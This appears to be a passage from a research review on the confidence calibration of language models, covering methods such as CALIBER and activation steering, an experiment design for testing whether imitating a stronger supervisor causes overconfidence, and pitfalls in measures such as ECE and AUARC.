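A learner has less information about its chances of being right when it first reads a question than after it has worked out an answer. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence at both points. The target for the early estimate is the share of the model's attempts at the question that are right, and the target for the later one is whether the particular answer is right. Both targets come from the learner's own results, as in RLCR and CalibSFT.

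Finlay and colleagues first tried training both estimates together from the start, but the early estimate soon settled on a few values and stayed there, so they trained it alone at first. Wang and colleagues observed much the same problem with RLCR. All the models in the table were trained only on mathematics problems, and the figures are the ECE of the final confidence.

| Test | 7B: correctness only | 7B: RLCR | 7B: CALIBER | 30B: correctness only | 30B: RLCR | 30B: CALIBER |
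|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| GPQA (science) | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

CALIBER's accuracy was never more than 2 points below the correctness-only model's. But the 30-billion-parameter RLCR model scored 42.8% on GPQA, compared with 59.9% for the correctness-only model.

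Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets to check whether the choice matters. In mathematics the swapped version of the smaller model was slightly better calibrated (an ECE of 0.024 against 0.028), but on the other three tests the original targets gave a lower ECE at both sizes. The comparison with RLCR is harder to interpret because the smaller CALIBER model spent 400 of its 500 training steps on the early estimate alone. It therefore had far less exposure to the reward for correct answers, which may itself have limited its overconfidence. Finlay and colleagues also used the mathematics test to decide which version of each model to report, so those scores are probably slightly too favourable.

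SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, and both CALIBER models got only about 5% of its questions right. Their calibration errors still imply an average stated confidence of roughly 35% for one model and 45% for the other. Training a learner to judge its own mathematics evidently carries over only in part to questions where it lacks the fact.

### Turning confidence down while the model runs

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, leave the model's weights alone and change its internal activity at the moment it states its confidence. They took questions that two 3-billion-parameter models had answered wrongly but confidently, put the true answer in place of the model's own, and kept the cases where confidence then dropped sharply. By comparing the model's activity with each answer, they identified ten components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that push confidence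 up. For each component they computed the average difference $v$ between the two conditions. At run time they replace its activity $h$ with

$$h - \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The model has already given its answer by then, so accuracy can't suffer.

At the best strength, ECE for Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.570 to 0.020 on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and from 0.171 to 0.074 on MMLU. For Qwen2.5-3B, it fell from 0.492 to 0.111 on PopQA and from 0.281 to 0.188 on MMLU. Eight of the ten Qwen components were the same on all three of Zhao and colleagues' tests, so the correction may well transfer to new tasks.

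However, the correction seems to work mostly by lowering confidence in general, without drawing on the learner's success rate. When Zhao and colleagues inserted a plausible wrong answer instead of the true one, confidence fell almost as much. Qwen was right on 62.5% of the MMLU questions, so stating 62.5% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.234, better than the 0.263 it reached with steering. They don't report AUROC. Platt scaling, a simple rescaling of the stated numbers, achieved a lower ECE in all four cases they compared, although it needs correct answers from the same test. Steering could therefore help a learner that has only copied too high a level of confidence, but there is no evidence that it helps a learner recognize its mistakes.

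### Would this repair a learner that copied a stronger supervisor?

None of these studies deliberately trained a learner on a stronger supervisor's answers, measured its overconfidence and then tried to remove that overconfidence. Alibaba built Qwen3-8B partly by distilling larger Qwen3 models, so the results of Ma and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues show that later training can improve a distilled model. They don't show how much of the model's overconfidence came from its teachers.

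One experiment by Damani and colleagues comes closer to testing this. Before RLCR, they fine-tuned a model on 500 of its own mathematics solutions, each followed by an analysis of possible errors written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. R1 gave no confidence scores. After both stages, the model was better calibrated on other tasks than with RLCR alone (an ECE of 0.18 versus 0.25), but its accuracy was 43.8%, below both RLCR alone (50.9%) and the original model (47.8%). Damani and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it knew. Since they didn't test the model between the two stages, we can't tell whether R1's text had made it overconfident or whether RLCR repaired anything. CaOPD, which takes its targets from the learner's own success rate during distillation, is the only method here tested directly against a better-informed teacher.

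RLCR may be able to correct overconfidence learned from a supervisor, because its reward is the same wherever the overconfidence came from. But the reward needs answers that a verifier can mark right or wrong, and results on NQOpen and SimpleQA suggest that training on mathematics won't fix confidence about obscure facts. Developers would probably have to include questions that the learner can't answer. For biographies and other long texts, where marking the whole response right or wrong gives little information, it may be easier to remove unknown claims before training, as Recall Rewrite does. If there are no correct answers to train on, developers can still use a weaker but better calibrated model to correct the learner's probabilities, though the learner itself will keep stating the same confidence.

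## How can one measure whether the gap caused the miscalibration?

An overconfident distilled model may have been just as overconfident before distillation. Michael and colleagues did not choose their 11 models for having imitated a stronger supervisor, yet the models' average stated confidence was 88% and their average accuracy 79%. A 9-percentage-point gap between confidence and accuracy after distillation is therefore not evidence that the supervisor caused the overconfidence.

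The average also hides large differences between tests. Here are the results for two of the models.

| Test | GPT-4o: confidence, accuracy | Gap | Llama 3.1 8B: confidence, accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SAT) | 79.4%, 93.1% | −13.7 points | 85.5%, 83.8% | +1.7 points |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 92.0%, 96.9% | −4.9 | 94.5%, 91.1% | +3.4 |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 93.3%, 85.3% | +8.0 | 86.0%, 69.3% | +16.7 |
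| Logic puzzles (LSAT) | 85.6%, 36.1% | +49.5 | 88.8%, 33.7% | +55.1 |

The gap between GPT-4o's confidence and its accuracy varies by 63 points depending on the test. Michael and colleagues' explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it falls by less than accuracy does when questions get harder. The results on questions about age at death, where only the difficulty varied, fit this explanation. When guesses up to 20 years off counted as correct, the models became underconfident, stating 80.5% confidence when the true chance was 92.0%.

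So anything that lowers a learner's accuracy will tend to widen the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, even if its confidence doesn't change. Training on correct text can do this. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), Qwen3-4B solved 92.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on the dataset's solutions cut this to 83.1%, while fine-tuning on the model's own solutions raised it to 94.6%. If both fine-tuned versions had stated the same confidence, their gaps would have differed by 11.5 points.

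Published documentation rarely provides a calibration baseline. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Qwen3, and found no calibration results. Anyone who wants to know how distillation changed a learner's calibration therefore has to measure it before distillation.

### Setting up the experiment

1. Choose one learner and one set of test questions. Before any training, have the learner answer each question several times, to find out how often it gets each one right.
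2. Choose several supervisors that differ in strength and in as little else as possible.
3. Have every supervisor answer the same training questions. Keep only questions that all of them got right, and edit the answers to have the same length and the same number of hedges.
4. Prepare two controls. One consists of the learner's own correct answers to those questions. The other consists of the strongest supervisor's answers with its expressed doubt left in.
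5. Train a fresh copy of the learner on each set of answers, with the same number of examples and training steps, and repeat each run with several random seeds.
6. Record accuracy, stated confidence, token confidence and discrimination before and after training, with the same prompts each time.

Step 2 is hard because strong models also write differently. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) describes a student with 600 million parameters that learned to summarize articles from a reasoning model. When the same recipe was used with a non-reasoning teacher of the same size as the first, the student's summaries were no better than the untrained model's. A study comparing only the reasoning teacher with a smaller chat model might have attributed the difference to size. One way to avoid this problem is to train one student on a supervisor from before reinforcement learning and another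 on the same supervisor afterward. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) compares how much such a teacher and its student improve, but notes that the student may also be learning things the teacher knew before reinforcement learning. Training a second student on the earlier teacher would show how much of the first student's improvement comes from that earlier knowledge.

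Step 4 includes the own-answers control because any fine-tuning can change confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that one pass of ordinary fine-tuning on SQuAD increased one measure of how well average token probability ranks good answers above bad ones, from 0.064 to 0.364. Other confidence scores shifted considerably between the first pass and the end of training, so the runs should also be compared at the same stage.

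Steps 3 and 4 conflict because the learner can only supply correct answers to questions it can sometimes solve. If every run uses those questions, none of the training text lies far beyond the learner's knowledge, and the experiment tests whether the learner copies a manner of writing, not what happens when it copies answers it doesn't know. Testing the knowledge gap takes another pair of runs, one on questions the learner can answer and one on questions it can't, with the same supervisor and style in both so that only the gap changes. Becker and colleagues did something similar when they varied the share of known claims, but they counted false claims and refusals and did not measure confidence.

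Step 6 can mislead because token confidence depends on the text before the answer. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare stated confidence with token confidence, but noticed that a model that has just written "therefore the answer should be C" will give C a very high probability, whatever probability it would have given C otherwise. A learner trained on long reasoning and one trained on terse answers could therefore differ in token confidence just because they write different text before the answer. Measuring token confidence after the bare question as well, as Kim and Kang did, would show how much it depends on that text.

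Having every trained learner rate the same list of answers would also help. Michael and colleagues did this with 1,790 answers, of which 52.1% were right, and told each model that the answers were its own. Accuracy was the same for every model, so differences in the gap between confidence and accuracy came entirely from confidence. That gap was 1.7 points for OpenAI's o3 and 43.6 for Claude Sonnet 4. The wording has to be the same for each learner, because instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. A learner may also judge supplied answers differently from those it works out itself, so this test can only supplement the main one.

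### An invented example

Suppose the experiment produced the following results. All the numbers are made up.

| Training text | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 60% | +18 points |
| The learner's own correct answers | 83% | 61% | +22 |
| A strong supervisor's terse answers | 93% | 59% | +34 |
| The same supervisor's answers with doubt kept | 80% | 60% | +20 |

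The gap in the third row is 16 points larger than the untrained learner's, but the supervisor's text accounts for only 12 of those points (34 − 22), because the gap grew by 4 points even when the learner trained on its own answers. Leaving out the doubt accounts for 14 points (34 − 20).

These two effects overlap, so adding them to get 26 would be wrong. The supervisor's text with its doubt left in produced a gap 2 points smaller than the learner's own answers did. Removing the doubt then added 14 points, which gives the total of 12. On this reading, the missing doubt caused the harm, and the supervisor's strength caused none by itself.

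Even that reading could be wrong. The learner's own answers presumably contained some doubt, while the terse answers contained none, so the 12 points could come from the change of author, the change of style, or both. The experiment needs another run in which the learner's own answers are equally terse. If that run had a gap of 33 points, almost any terse text would have the same effect, and the supervisor's strength would explain only 1 point. If it had a gap of 24, the supervisor's strength would explain 10. Another run could use terse answers from a weaker supervisor. If strength matters, the gap should be smaller with the weaker supervisor than with the strong one.

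The 14 points have a similar problem. Answers that express doubt are longer, and the doubt often leads to a check or a second attempt, so the learner may benefit from the checks rather than the expressions of doubt. Padding the terse answers to the same length with restatements of the question would at least rule out length as the cause.

Chance could also produce a difference of this size. With 100 test questions and accuracy near 60%, each gap has a standard error of about 5 points. If the two runs' errors were independent, the 95% margin on the difference between the gaps would be about 14 points, which is larger than the effect. With 500 questions, the margin would be about 6 points. A paired comparison would usually be more precise, because both runs answer the same questions. Neither margin includes the variation between training runs, so step 5 uses several seeds.

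### Where should the extra confidence appear?

If the learner has copied the confidence of a supervisor that knows more, the extra confidence should be concentrated on questions that the supervisor gets right and the learner gets wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* makes this prediction for agents and adds that a student agent's mistakes lead it into situations its teacher never encounters. Student and teacher should therefore be compared from the same starting points.

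The test should compare the change in the learner's confidence between two groups of questions that it gets wrong. Comparing confidence minus accuracy between questions it gets wrong and questions it gets right would give a positive result every time, whoever taught the learner. For example, a learner that always states 90% confidence is overconfident by 90 points on the questions it gets wrong and underconfident by 10 points on those it gets right.

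In the invented example, suppose the learner gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and the supervisor gets 28 of those 40 right. Training the learner on the supervisor's terse answers, rather than on its own answers, raises its confidence by 20 points on those 28 questions and by 5 points on the other 12. One would expect this 15-point difference if the learner had picked up the supervisor's confidence where the supervisor had grounds for it. If confidence had risen by 10 points in both groups, the learner would more likely have picked up a generally confident manner.

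A positive result from this test is stronger evidence than a negative one. A supervisor that is as sure of its wrong answers as of its right ones gives the learner no pattern to copy, so researchers should first check that the supervisor was less confident on the 12 questions. A learner that can't tell which questions its supervisor would find hard will become more confident on all of them, as in the earlier calculation with randomly placed hedges, even though the capability gap is the cause. Researchers must also sort the questions using several of the learner's answers to each from before training, because with only one, a question the learner gets right half of the time lands in either group by luck.

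Existing studies have done parts of this measurement. Burns and colleagues measured how often students agreed with their supervisors on questions the supervisors got wrong. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation* samples several answers per problem to separate kinds of gap between teacher and student, though it measures only accuracy. Hao and colleagues grouped questions by a small model's confidence and compared that confidence with a large model's on the same questions, to decide when to call the large model.

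Busbridge and colleagues come closest to answering this. They grouped predictions by the teacher's confidence and compared the student's confidence in each group. Students trained only on the teacher's top choice were more confident than the teacher at every level, except that with the largest teachers they were less confident where the teacher was most confident. The students' excess confidence was therefore not concentrated where the teacher was confident. This fits the explanation that their training left out the teacher's uncertainty better than the explanation that they copied confidence that was justified for the teacher. But a student can't be much more confident than a teacher that is already near 100%, and a teacher's confidence is only a proxy for whether it is right.

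### Expected calibration error can hide the effect

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how answers are grouped by stated confidence. Suppose a learner states 82% confidence on half of its answers and gets 92% of them right, and states 88% on the other half and gets 78% right. With groups 10 points wide, all the answers fall into one group with 85% average confidence and 85% accuracy, so the ECE is zero. With groups 5 points wide, it is 0.10. Busbridge and colleagues used 21 groups of equal width, Hao and colleagues used 15 groups with equal numbers of answers, and Michael and colleagues used ten groups plus one for answers at exactly 100%, so their ECE values aren't strictly comparable. ECE is also biased upward in small samples, because random differences between confidence and accuracy count as error in either direction.

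ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, which is a more serious problem here. Yao and colleagues found that a student's ECE fell and then rose as its supervisor got stronger, but the student could have been overconfident or underconfident at either end of that curve.

Measures of discrimination have the opposite limitation. If training adds 12 points to every confidence the learner states, the ranking of its answers by confidence doesn't change, so its AUROC doesn't change either.

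Rising accuracy can also hide rising confidence, as it did in the self-distillation experiments. Easy tests make this worse. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* notes that high accuracy on simple question sets hides the overconfidence of reasoning models, because a model that is right 97% of the time can't be more than 3 points overconfident on average. Questions the learner gets right about half the time leave room for an effect in either direction.

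### Tied scores

Language models state so few different confidence values that ties can decide which method looks best. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It used only eight confidence values on the whole dataset, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers.

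Merdjanovska and colleagues studied AUARC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. The curve shows how accurate the remaining answers are as one rejects more of the least confident ones. With only eight confidence values, there are few possible cutoffs. On the film reviews, rejecting 23.6% of the answers gave 97.9% accuracy, and the next available cutoff rejected 39.7%. Many researchers join such points with straight lines, which assumes cutoffs between them that don't exist. The researchers compared five ways of measuring confidence on four datasets. With straight lines, the share of four sampled answers that agree ranked first, at 0.808. With steps, which are correct here, it ranked last, at 0.683, not far above the 0.652 that random numbers scored.

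This matters for distillation because training can reduce the number of values a learner uses, and the straight lines would then overstate the trained learner's performance more than the untrained one's. *ShiftGuard* (2026) handles ties by averaging over every possible order of the tied answers. If ten answers share a score and four are wrong, each accepted answer adds 0.4 expected errors.

Merdjanovska and colleagues also propose a finer way to read stated confidence, which weights every possible digit by the probability the model gave it instead of using only the number the model wrote. If the model gave the tens digit a 60% chance of being 9 and a 40% chance of being 8, and was sure of the 5, the result is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 80 + 5 = 91%. This increased the number of different values per dataset from at most 12 to at least 630, while average ECE barely changed (0.234 against 0.235). The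 method could therefore detect small shifts in confidence even when a learner habitually writes "95%".

### Which answers count?

Fine-tuning changes how often a learner refuses, hedges or ignores the requested format, and researchers often exclude such responses. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 responses such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure" because they had no rule for scoring them. They also kept only questions that every model had answered properly, which reduced the logic test from 230 questions to 86. These exclusions were reasonable for comparing finished models, but in a distillation experiment, discarding hedged answers would remove the learner's most doubtful responses, and more of them from the run that kept the supervisor's doubt.

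In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, a control model trained on shuffled confidence targets began writing long explanations instead of the expected answer format. Only 66 of its 498 answers to a multiple-choice exam could be read automatically. The calibration measured on those 66 may not hold for the other 432.

*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) computes accuracy over all responses but confidence measures only over those with a valid score. The ECE is still consistent, but a reader who subtracts the published accuracy from the mean confidence may get a misleading gap. Suppose 60 of 100 responses are right, and 20 of the wrong ones lack a score. If the learner states 75% confidence on the other 80, its true gap is zero, because 60 of those 80 are right, but the subtraction gives +15 points. The simplest safeguard is to ask for a best guess and a probability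 even when the learner would otherwise refuse, and to report how often it refused.

### Words of doubt are not confidence

Counts of words like "wait" and "maybe" may be a poor measure of confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared two chat models with versions fine-tuned on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The study used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate how decisive the wording was from 0 to 1, and measured internal confidence on the same scale from token probabilities. These are the results on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions.

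| Model | Decisiveness of wording, before → after | Internal confidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 → 0.46 | 0.74 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 → 0.58 | 0.91 → 0.82 |

Both models sounded much more hesitant after training. Gani and colleagues conclude that the hesitation doesn't reflect lower internal confidence. This is right for Llama, but Qwen's internal confidence did fall by this measure, though far less than its decisiveness. Qwen's internal confidence rose slightly by another measure that also uses the model's hidden states. The choice of measure matters in general, since across reasoning traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the measure based on token probabilities and only 0.10 with one based on whether the model would write the same step again.

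Training on R1's outputs can also have the reverse effect. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 sounded more decisive than Alibaba's own version but had lower token confidence. A researcher who looked only at the wording would have concluded that this student had become more confident.

### What published studies have done

Several studies meet parts of the design.

| Study | Same learner throughout | Supervisor's strength varied | Own-answers control | Supervisor's doubt kept in one run | Confidence measured |
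|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busbridge and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, as probabilities | Token |
| Yao and colleagues | Yes | Yes, among weak supervisors | No, true labels instead | In every run, as probabilities | Probability that one reply is better, from an added scoring layer |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, at each model size | No, only its information | No | No | Stated |
| *Winning Big with Small Models* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None |

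*Winning Big with Small Models* (2025) includes a control that the other studies lack, which is training models on their own answers. Llama 3 models learned to answer questions about products from either their own answers or those of the more capable GPT-4o, and the two kinds of training reduced false claims by similar amounts. This may be because models learn better from text that resembles their own. If so, the resemblance could also affect confidence, and the two kinds of training would differ in more than the supervisor's strength. Zhang and colleagues avoid this difference by using one model as both teacher and student, but their design can therefore test only an information gap.

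Medina and colleagues also trained the same image classifier with several teachers. Their weakest teacher was fairly well calibrated and a more accurate one was overconfident, so the teachers differed in calibration as well as in strength. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* shows how to avoid this confound. Its students differed only in the source of the confidence scores they learned from, and their stated confidence followed those scores even on new kinds of questions.

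Busbridge and colleagues' study meets more of the design's requirements than any other. They varied the teacher's size and kept the student the same. Learning from the teacher's full distribution is much like the run that keeps the supervisor's doubt, and learning from its first choice is like the run on terse answers. As described earlier, students of larger teachers were not worse calibrated under either kind of training, which they should have been if a larger gap by itself caused overconfidence.

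That result counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which a stronger supervisor always makes the learner more overconfident. It doesn't show whether the hypothesis holds for written answers, because the design calls for equal correctness and a larger teacher's first choices are right more often. The students were also predicting the next token of web text and were not asked to state their confidence. A learner of a few billion parameters could state its confidence and could also produce its own correct answers for the missing control.
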